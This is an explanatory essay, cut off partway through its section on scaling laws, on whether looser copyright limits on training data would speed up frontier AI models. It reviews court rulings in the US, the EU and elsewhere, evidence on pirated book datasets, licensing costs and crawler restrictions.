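# Would weaker copyright limits on training data speed up frontier AI?

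## What the question asks and which legal limits apply

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text. Most of that text belongs to people or companies, such as novelists, newspapers and programmers. Copyright gives these owners the exclusive right to copy their work, and AI developers have mostly copied it without asking. Rights holders have filed dozens of lawsuits in response, and several governments are considering whether to permit AI training by statute. One of the main arguments for doing so is that freer access to data would bring better models sooner, and that countries that keep strict rules will fall behind. This is a claim about cause and effect, which evidence can help test if the claim is stated precisely.

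### How training copies text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and compares its prediction at each position with the token that follows. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. The model picks up a good deal of grammar and history without anyone programming them in, because they help with prediction.

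After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on written examples of good answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test. Developers commission much of this material or have models generate it, so other people's copyright still affects post-training, but less than it affects pretraining.

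AI developers copy text at every stage, from collecting it to training on it. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads and stores each page. Engineers remove menus, adverts and duplicates, convert the remaining text into tokens and store it again. During training, processors load the tokens into memory batch by batch. Each of these steps can legally count as a reproduction, even though no person reads the result. It is harder to say whether the finished model is also a copy, because models memorise some passages well enough to repeat them but retain most of their training text only as a diffuse influence on the parameters.

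Nearly everything a web crawler collects is under copyright. Under the Berne Convention, a treaty that almost every country has joined, protection begins automatically when the author writes the work down, with no need for registration or a © sign. It lasts for at least fifty years after the author's death (seventy in the European Union and, for most newer works, the United States). The originality requirement is low enough that a forum post or product review of a few sentences often qualifies. Copyright does not cover facts, ideas, old books, works of the US federal government or court opinions, and some owners release text or code under open licences that let anyone use, change and share it. But a strict rule that developers need permission would still cover most of the web, including millions of pages whose owners have never considered licensing them and would be hard to find.

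### A question with a measurable answer

The testable question is how much sooner, in months, frontier models would reach a given level than under today's rules if training on any lawfully obtained work needed no permission. Frontier models are the most capable general models in existence at a given time. Because the imagined reform covers only lawfully obtained works, it would not legalise pirate libraries or oblige publishers to open archives they keep behind a login.

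To estimate how much time looser copyright limits could save, researchers can express the value of extra data as a compute-equivalent, the change in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) that would alter the loss by the same amount. Suppose looser rules release data equivalent to multiplying training compute by *g*, while bigger training runs and better methods together multiply effective compute by *r* every year. The reform then brings each level of capability forward by ln(*g*) / ln(*r*) years. If *r* = 4, a value chosen only for illustration, data equivalent to 10% more compute would save about 25 days, and data equivalent to twice the compute would save six months. The same gain in data saves less time when the field is moving faster for other reasons.

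The formula also shows that a one-off release of data would bring every later milestone forward by the same interval without changing the pace afterwards. Weaker copyright limits would raise the pace only if the law were holding back a share of useful data that grows every year.

Weaker copyright limits would speed up frontier AI only if three conditions hold. Copyright must be keeping developers from training on data they would otherwise use. Those data must make models better. The improvement must also appear at the frontier, rather than in a legal search tool, a model for a language with little text online, or a start-up that cannot afford licences. People who argue about AI and copyright often establish one of these conditions and assume the others. An experiment could prove that books improve models, but this would not show that weaker limits speed up frontier AI if every large developer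 can already buy and scan the books.

The effect of loosening copyright rules is also a separate question from the effect of tightening them, though both sides of the policy debate have an interest in blurring the two. Developers of frontier models already train on a large part of the public web. Removing the remaining legal obstacles would add whatever is left, while a strict permission rule could take away much of what they have now. Since each additional batch of similar data usually helps less than the one before, the harm from tightening could be much larger than the benefit from loosening. So if a model trained only on openly licensed text is weaker, that is evidence about the effect of tightening, but poor evidence that loosening would help.

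The baseline for this comparison, "today's rules," is only partly settled. In the United States especially, courts are still deciding what the rules are.

### The United States

The US Copyright Act has no provision on AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges apply it case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the purpose factor, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose or adds something of a different character.

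Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued the developer of Claude, which had bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and had also downloaded more than seven million files from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was highly transformative and a fair use, and that scanning the purchased copies was also fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated files was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

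On Alsup's reading, an American developer may already train on a lawfully obtained copy, which is most of what the imagined reform would allow. If other courts come to agree with him, the reform would change little in US law, and that would weaken the first step in the argument that it would speed up frontier AI.

Judge Vince Chhabria was much less comfortable with that conclusion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over books that Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria ruled for Meta because these authors had produced no useful evidence of harm to their market, but he wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. His reason was market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can help people produce so many romance novels that human authors sell fewer, even if no single output copies anyone. Alsup had dismissed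 a similar argument, comparing the model to schoolchildren who learn to write and go on to compete with the authors they read. Neither ruling binds another judge. The two judges disagree on what may be the decisive point for generative AI, and well-prepared plaintiffs could get a different result from Chhabria.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training did so on 29 September 2026, in a case about a legal search engine rather than a frontier model. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built the engine to take legal questions in plain language and return relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright. To train it to recognize relevant passages, Ross hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos, as Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounted in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Each memo contained a question and four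 to six passages, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters took many of their questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. The best passages were most often those that Westlaw had already linked to those headnotes.

This resembles post-training more than pretraining. Ross wanted the headnotes to create labelled pairs of questions and correct answers, not as a large body of text for learning English.

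Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut its platform the following year, citing the cost of the litigation. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in Delaware, largely declined to decide it without a trial. He then changed his mind, as the law firm Jenner & Block explained in *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, and in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for a three-judge panel, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

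*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the panel's fair-use reasoning factor by factor. On the purpose of the use, the judges accepted that training was an intermediate step, arguably a little different from what Westlaw does, but they looked at what the training was for. Ross, like Westlaw, used headnotes to help people find law, so its use was "minimally transformative, at best". The nature of the works slightly favoured Ross, because headnotes are published and largely factual. Ross pointed out that it had taken well under one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and thought Ross had no need to take any. Market harm favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. It had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

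Montgomery-Reeves tried to limit the ruling's reach. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it created no new expression and only returned existing passages. Even so, copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, titled his commentary *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad access to knowledge, thinks the panel got it wrong. His *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) faults its handling of fair use and of merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can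 be expressed in only a few ways. Merger might plausibly cover a one-sentence statement of a legal rule.

Before the argument in June, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, set out how the Ross case differs from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's system was not generative, it used summaries that involved little creativity, and it competed more directly with the source of its data. A general chatbot has a better claim than Ross's system to a new purpose, and it is a less obvious replacement for any one book. But novels and journalism are more creative than those summaries, and courts protect creative work more strongly.

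The unresolved disagreement is probably over whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Bibas counted the fees Thomson Reuters might have charged, as harm to a potential market for AI training data. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such fees, reasoning that an owner cannot prove a right to be paid by pointing to the payment it would like. If appeals courts side with Bibas, the growing trade in licences for training data would weigh against fair use.

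Older software cases excused copying that was necessary to reach material nobody owned. In the Ross case, the company could have drafted its own questions from ten million free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. A generative developer that wants to use the older cases therefore has reason to show that protected text is indispensable, and that no mix of free and licensed material would be enough. Because this gives developers a legal motive to rate the value of protected data highly, their statements about it deserve some discount.

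The Third Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but the largest suits over generative AI are in California and New York. Ross told the court in October that it would seek a new hearing, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 requires member states to let anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material online, this reservation, or opt-out, should be machine-readable. Many sites express it in robots.txt, a file listing pages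 that crawlers should not visit. Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural heritage institutions a similar permission for scientific research, but owners cannot opt out of it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who place general-purpose models on the European market must also have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

Legislators agreed on this wording before ChatGPT existed, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether "text and data mining" includes training a generative model. The Court of Justice of the European Union now has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, says that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. A court in Budapest sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

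Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An advocate general is an independent adviser to the Court, whose judges often follow the advice but are not bound by it. Szpunar advised the Court to declare both training questions inadmissible, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He reasoned that there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not the "online use" of press publications that the publishers' special right covers.

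In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) still discussed training, but warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. He argued that training involves reproducing protected works, and he considered the copies that developers make before and during training separately from the trained model itself. He then assessed the copies under the text and data mining exception. The international "three-step test" limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice its owner, but in his view it gives no reason to interpret the exception differently. His argument tends to favour developers, as long as they have lawful access and respect opt-outs. However, he concluded that retrieval, where a chatbot fetches news articles in real time to answer a question, can infringe publishers' rights in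 certain circumstances.

If the Court accepts Szpunar's advice on admissibility, it will not rule on training, and the scope of Article 4 will stay unsettled for some time. Meanwhile, national courts are reaching their own decisions. In November 2025, in a suit by the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies outside the exception. The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 premises about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers are able to bargain, and Schrepel objects that no competition authority has found this.

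In Europe, the opt-out for copyright owners matters most for speed. The amount of data withheld depends on how many owners use the opt-out and how many developers comply, and neither number is in the statute. Abolishing the opt-out would be the closest European equivalent of weakening copyright limits on training data.

### Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Australia

Japan has one of the world's most permissive rules. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone to use works for data analysis, commercially or not, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. Owners have no formal opt-out, but the permission does not cover uses that would unreasonably prejudice their interests. Government guidance lists copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis as an example.

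Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including by commercial users, if the user has lawful access to the work. Copyright owners cannot exclude this permission by contract. Lawyers there are still working out the exception's limits. *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (Singapore Academy of Law, January 2026) examines access in breach of contract and machine-readable directives on websites, then applies the exception to each stage of building a model, from data collection to safety training.

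The UK's statutory copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company generally needs licences to train a commercial model there. The government concluded in a March 2026 report on copyright and AI that it needed to do more work before choosing a long-term approach. In August, responding to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, it said it would change the law only if confident that the changes were workable and supported the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy.

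Australia has no general copyright exception for AI training, and firms have so far been unable to train legally on Australian content, as Information Age reported in *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (September 2026). The article described two proposals from confidential consultation papers that a senator had tabled in parliament. Under the first, AI companies could train on any unprotected Australian material once they had made deals with enough rights companies. Under the second, collecting societies would license whole fields of work, including work by non-members. Under both, creators could opt out only by protecting their work digitally.

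Copyright is territorial, meaning that the law of the place where the copying happens normally governs it. A developer whom Australian law stops from training in Queensland can train in Texas on the same web pages. According to Information Age, Anthropic will probably use a planned Queensland data centre to run its Claude models and do the training elsewhere unless the law changes. For a frontier developer with data centres in several countries, a strict rule in one of them may change where training happens without removing any data from the model. The same rule would constrain a small Australian firm that has nowhere else to train. The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs is meant to address this problem, since the Act's preamble says the duty should apply wherever the training took place. Szpunar's opinion also considers whether European law can protect copyright owners against training abroad.

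### Limits outside copyright

Copyright is only one of the limits on developers' access to data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal information even when it is public, so developers need a legal basis to train on it. Websites prohibit scraping in their terms of service, databases restrict how subscribers may use their content, and a growing number of sites block crawlers. A statute that made all training lawful under copyright could leave these limits in place, although legislatures can also address contract terms, as Singapore did by preventing contracts from overriding its copyright exception.

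In the Ross litigation, Thomson Reuters sued for interference with contract as well as copyright infringement. According to Brinsa, Ross had tried to access Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after hearing that this broke Westlaw's terms. Even if US copyright law had allowed all training, Ross would still have had no right to log in.

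## What developers already train on, and what it costs them

Looser copyright rules can speed up frontier models only if the current rules keep useful text from developers. For books, the record mostly suggests that they don't. Companies that could not get permission, or did not want to wait for it, copied the books anyway, and the resulting lawsuits have revealed much about how they did it and what they thought the books were worth.

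### Pirated books in commercial models

In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser posted about 196,000 books online as a plain-text dataset called Books3. He wanted independent researchers to have something like the book collections he presumed OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The files came from Bibliotik, a shadow library, which is a site that offers books, papers or films for free download regardless of copyright. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, then included Books3 in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte dataset that anyone could download.

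The *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the training data for Meta's first two generations of Llama models. About two-thirds came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. The rest came from Wikipedia, the code site GitHub, scientific papers, question-and-answer forums and two collections of books, one of them Books3.

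Meta's researchers wanted more books. One employee called them the best resource the team could think of, and another wrote that getting them quickly was "really important". An expert witness for Meta said that books are "long but consistent", so they teach a model to keep track of a large amount of text at once, and that their grammar is better than the web's. In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, a shadow library with millions of titles, to find out whether its contents were worth training on. It planned to license those works, or similar ones, if they proved useful. Licensing talks stalled, and in spring 2023, after the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' allegation, in a lawsuit against Meta, that Zuckerberg approved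 this himself. In early 2024 Meta added Anna's Archive, which combines several shadow libraries.

Anthropic did much the same. According to Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, the company downloaded Books3, then at least five million files from LibGen and two million from another pirate collection.

These book collections are small by the standards of pretraining. If a typical book has 100,000 words, Books3 holds roughly 25 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the more than 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. Five million books of the same length would come to about 4%. If books matter to frontier models, it must be because of their quality.

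OpenAI has disclosed less, so outsiders have tried to infer what it used. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested its models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, which publishes programming manuals. The publisher puts the first 1,500 characters of every chapter, plus all of chapters one and four, online for free and keeps the rest behind a paywall. The researchers cut the books into 13,962 paragraphs and turned each into a multiple-choice quiz, in which the model had to pick out the original when it was listed alongside three machine-written paraphrases. They ran every quiz in all 24 possible orders because models tend to favour certain positions.

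A capable model can sometimes identify human prose that was not in its training data, so the raw scores prove little. The study therefore compared books published before a model's training data ended with books published afterwards, which cannot have been in that data. The resulting figure is the probability that a randomly chosen earlier book scores higher than a randomly chosen later one, so 50% means the scores do not separate the two groups. GPT-4o's figure was 82% on paywalled text and only 64% on the free samples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data end two years earlier, had 54% on paywalled text and 64% on the free samples. All 34 books were in LibGen.

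This evidence is only suggestive. Tim O'Reilly founded the publisher whose books were tested, and 34 books is a small sample. Older and newer books may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. To check for that, the researchers ran GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same data cutoff, and it scored close to chance. But the check is weak because, as they admit, a smaller model may remember less. They also note that OpenAI could have received some passages from users who pasted them into a chat.

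### What inclusion in Books3 does to a model

Evidence that a developer trained on a book does not show whether the book improved the model. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tried to measure the effect in commercial models without access to the developers' training data. They gathered catalogue records for 794,081 books and matched 518,684 of them to Goodreads, a book-review site. They needed full texts to write test questions and took them from LibGen. Their final sample was 12,916 books, 6,349 of them in Books3.

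Their test is called a "name cloze". From each book they took up to 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens, each with exactly one name in it. They blanked out the name and asked the model to fill it in, without telling it which book the passage came from. In one passage, from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the right answer is "Grover". Nobody could work that out from the passage alone, and people score about zero on tests of this kind.

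Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because pirates favour popular books, which are also quoted all over the web. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes a book's chance of being in Books3 but should not affect the model's score in any other way. The number of titles in Books3 climbs steeply from about 2007, peaks between 2011 and 2014 and falls sharply after 2018, probably because Bibliotik was most active in those years. A book from 2018 is much more likely to be in the collection than one from 2022, regardless of its merits. They first predicted each book's chance of inclusion from its publication year, then estimated how test scores changed with the predicted chance.

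| Model | Average score on the name test | Gain from inclusion in Books3 | Gain relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Gemini | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 point | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | none detectable | none detectable |

The widely repeated figure was a 21–23% gain for OpenAI's models, or two or three more correct names per hundred in absolute terms. The estimates hardly changed when Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for each book's popularity and ratings.

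The gain was larger for less popular books. Jia and Nagaraj divided the sample into four groups by number of Goodreads reviews, and the effect shrank as the number of reviews rose. For books with more than a thousand reviews it turned negative, which they call puzzling. They attribute the general pattern to substitution. A model can learn the names in a famous novel from reviews, summaries and fan sites, so the text itself adds little, whereas an obscure book may have no other trace in the training data. Popularity also affects how much of a book a model memorises. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* reports that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of that book but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

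Two features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain, one because it may inflate the estimate and the other because it may shrink it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data end in September 2021, so the model would do badly on a book from 2022 whether or not it had been pirated. Books3 has almost no books from 2022, so the method may credit Books3 with some of the difference that the cutoff date causes. The second feature is that every book in the sample, including the controls, was available on LibGen, which Meta and Anthropic both downloaded. If they trained on it, their training data included many of the control books too, and the comparison would understate how much the full text helps. That may partly explain why the gains for Llama and Claude look so small.

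The more basic objection is that the test measures memorisation rather than general performance. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag points out in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that earlier researchers had used the same name test to detect memorisation, and he does not see how it becomes a measure of "performance" in a new paper. He argues that we can learn "almost nothing" about general performance from the score. Remembering that the character on the branch is Grover has little to do with summarising a contract, following instructions or reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. Better statistics cannot fix this, because they would only give a cleaner estimate of how Books3 affects name recall.

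Sag seems right about the main point, and Jia and Nagaraj concede much of it. They call their test narrow and say more work is needed to connect it to general ability. Their paper is good evidence that several companies' models learned from the text of these books, or from something very like it. The pattern of substitution also suggests that protected text is most valuable where nothing else covers the same material. But the paper does not show that pirated books made GPT-4o a fifth better at anything people use it for.

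### A whole library against a single book

Court documents describe a more direct test by Meta, an ablation, in which researchers change one part of the training data and measure the result. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site that summarised Business Insider's reporting, Meta's researchers replaced some of the training data with books from LibGen and retrained a Llama model. Adding science, technology and fiction books raised its score by 4.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Adding only fiction raised it by 6%. Scores on SIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, rose by up to 5.5%.

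These are the most relevant numbers in the case because they come from a developer deciding what to do, before it had a legal position to defend. But both benchmarks date from 2019 and test close reading of ordinary prose, where one would expect novels to help, so they provide little evidence about mathematics or programming. Oddly, training on fiction alone gave better results than training on fiction together with science and technology. The technical books may have been worse for yes-or-no questions, or results may vary randomly by a point or two between training runs.

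Meta gave a very different number in court, where one of its expert witnesses said a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". The computer scientist Nick Vincent discussed the figure in an April 2025 post, citing Vanity Fair.

Both numbers can be true. Suppose a library the size of Books3, about 200,000 books, improves a score by 5%. Spread evenly, that is 0.000025% per book, more than 2,000 times smaller than the expert's upper limit of 0.06%. No experiment could detect an effect that small, because training the same model twice with different random settings changes its scores by much more. So "less than 0.06%" is the limit of what the experiment could measure, not an estimate of a book's value.

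Even with perfect measurements, the values of single books would not add up to the value of the library. The value of one book to a model is the performance with the whole collection minus the performance with that book removed. If two histories cover the same war, removing either one barely lowers performance because the other is still there, so each appears worthless. Without either book, though, the model would lack their information about the war. The more books overlap, the more a one-at-a-time test understates their combined contribution. Vincent concludes that the right group size depends on the purpose, and that for markets and lawsuits it depends on how far the owners can act together. An author bargaining alone has almost nothing of value to sell, while all publishers together might have a great deal. He suggests measuring value for firms, groups of firms or whole sectors.

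The whole library is the right unit for measuring copyright law's effect on progress, because a statute would make all the books available or unavailable at once.

Both sides in *Kadrey* had conflicting incentives, so neither gave a neutral estimate of how much the books mattered. Meta told the court that the case raised a question of "existential importance" for generative AI in the United States, while also maintaining that no single book mattered. The plaintiffs wanted to sell their books as valuable training data, but they also needed to show that Meta had a choice. In their *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), they answered that Meta had built models without LibGen and that piracy had made its models only "marginally better" than some of its competitors'. The ablation results, a few percent on two reading tests, fit the plaintiffs' description better than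 Meta's.

### What lawful access costs

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz*, which the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, covers about 480,000 pirated works at roughly $3,000 each. Anthropic had downloaded far more files, but many were duplicates or did not meet the conditions for payment, which included registration with the US Copyright Office. The settlement resolves only the piracy claims, so a reform that permitted training on lawfully obtained works would not have saved Anthropic any of that money.

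The print books that Anthropic bought and scanned were much cheaper. Alsup wrote that it spent many millions of dollars on millions of copies, often second-hand. If buying and scanning a book costs $20 (a guess, and probably high for bulk purchases), half a million books would cost $10 million, compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid for about that number of pirated works. If Alsup's reading of fair use survives on appeal, copyright adds little more than the price of the books to an American developer's costs.

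Licences cost far more per book. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) collects public reports of deals, including one in which HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the money equally with the authors. At that rate, Books3 would cost nearly $1 billion and seven million books would cost $35 billion. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for its services, and it pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith $16 million a year. Academic publishers have charged less. Jia and Nagaraj mention about $10 million for a Taylor & Francis deal covering some 3,000 journals, and about $23 million for one-time access to Wiley's papers.

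These prices are a poor guide to what the text adds to a model. Part of the money buys protection from a lawsuit, and a contract with a news publisher may also include the right to show current articles in answers, which is separate from training on an archive. The sample is also small. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) found 73 publicly announced deals, 57 of which had no public price. The disclosed amounts came to $677.3 million, but the true total must be higher, perhaps much higher.

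Licensing would still cost little beside what developers spend on computing. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. Meta expected capital expenditure of as much as $40 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), so the licences would have cost 0.25% of that year's investment. In January 2026 it forecast between $115 billion and $135 billion for the year. Much of Meta's capital expenditure pays for data centres that serve advertising and last for years, so a fairer comparison is with spending on model development alone. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. The News Corp deal, at some $50 million a year, is 1% of that.

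Judge Chhabria wrote that if copyrighted works are as necessary as the companies say, "they will figure out a way to compensate ...".

Meta's own attempt to license books is the best evidence against him, because money was not the main obstacle. Publishers generally did not own the right to license their books for AI training. Individual authors did, and no organisation could sell those rights on behalf of all of them. Publishers that did hold the rights held them only for particular regions. Some publishers ignored Meta's approaches, and only one named a price. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that no market for licensing these authors' books for training exists and that none is likely to form. If every book needs a separate negotiation, a permission rule can shut out a company with $100 million to spend, and a statute would remove that obstacle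 at once.

There are two reasons to discount this. Meta stopped trying to license books once it had confirmed that LibGen contained most of the works offered by the publishers it was talking to, so nobody knows whether it could have reached deals by continuing. It also had a legal motive not to license them. The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025) quotes internal messages in which a director of engineering said that if Meta licensed "one single book", it could no longer rely on fair use. The messages also include complaints that licensing was "unreasonably expensive" and "incredibly slow", with delivery taking four weeks or more. A delay of that length is a nuisance, but it is far from determining how fast frontier AI advances.

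### What a change in the law would leave in place

Weaker copyright limits would not help a developer train on text it cannot obtain. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite estimates that leading models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and that most of the rest is in private databases, behind logins and in specialist collections. Those estimates count everything from bank records to machine logs, and much of that would be useless for training a language model. But changing copyright law would not give developers access to the useful private data either, such as companies' internal documents. Many books are also hard to obtain. According to an internal Meta message quoted by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, the company got only 5% of the world's books from Anna's Archive. Many of the missing books probably exist only on paper, and somebody would have to find and scan them.

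Contractual restrictions would also survive weaker copyright limits, as the Ross case suggested. When Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for scraping its site, it made no copyright claim and relied instead on breach of its user agreement and related state-law claims. Breaking through a paywall can also violate US rules against circumventing technical protection, which would need separate reform.

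Publishers have been adding restrictions quickly. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that supply text to three widely used training datasets, tracking changes in each site's robots.txt file and terms of service. Between April 2023 and April 2024, sites holding about 5% of all tokens in C4, one of the three datasets, began refusing AI crawlers entirely. Among the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, the proportion was more than 28%. Sites holding 45% of C4's tokens restricted crawling in their terms of service. The restricted sites are disproportionately important because news organisations, forums and other sites with fresh, edited text were the quickest to object.

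A robots.txt file is only a request, and in the United States it has no clear legal force. New restrictions have therefore shifted towards blocking at the network level, which is harder to ignore and does not need a court to enforce it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025, and said that more than a million existing customers had already chosen to block them.

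This weakens the case for reform in two ways. Abolishing the European opt-out would let developers ignore an opt-out written in a text file, but Cloudflare could still block their crawlers. Owners who lost their legal protection would also have more reason to lock their sites, so some of the text that a reform was meant to release would move behind logins.

The restrictions could slow progress continually rather than set it back once, because they block access to new writing, and the amount blocked grows every year. Developers already hold years of archived web pages, and a refusal in 2026 does not delete a copy made in 2021. If fresh text from good sources matters a great deal to frontier models, looser copyright limits would have a lasting effect, though only where the barrier is legal rather than technical.

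### Which developers the limits bind

The largest developers have several ways around each restriction. Meta trains on public and licensed data, public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and people's conversations with its AI products. Changing copyright law would not give a rival the same material. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals that Jia, Oala and colleagues found, and Google in another six. Companies of this size can buy and scan a library, sign with the main news publishers and pay a settlement if a court rules against them. For them copyright is mostly an added expense, fairly small next to their spending on chips, plus some legal risk that is hard to price.

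Smaller developers face the same prices as OpenAI with much less money. A licence of $16 million a year may be a fifth of a start-up's entire funding. One penalty on the scale of the *Bartz* settlement would put most of them out of business, and, as Ross found, the cost of a lawsuit can be enough. They have no social network to draw training data from, and they depend more heavily on Common Crawl, which loses pages whenever a site blocks its crawler. Licensing also favours large developers because negotiating each deal and checking who owns the rights costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion.

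Open and academic projects are probably in the worst position. A company can train on scanned books without publishing anything about them, but a project that releases its dataset gives every rights holder evidence of what it copied, and redistributing books is much harder to defend than training on them. Presser, for example, built Books3 to give outsiders something like what he thought the leading companies had. The full text has since gone offline because of copyright complaints, while the companies have kept their models and at least one of them has bought the books.

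## Scaling laws and the value of more data

A reform that gave developers text they cannot use today would speed up frontier AI only if more text made the models better. Researchers estimate this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Repeating a frontier training run with more data would cost far too much, so researchers train hundreds of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to larger scales.

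### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a power law as they added parameters, data or compute, so each successive doubling cut it by about the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5% when data and compute were plentiful. They concluded that a developer with a larger compute budget should use nearly all of it to train a bigger model. They estimated that the ideal amount of data grows only as compute to the power 0.27, so a run with 100 times the compute would need about 3.5 times the text.

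On that view, developers would rarely run short of text, and copyright law could do little to slow frontier AI. Developers built models accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

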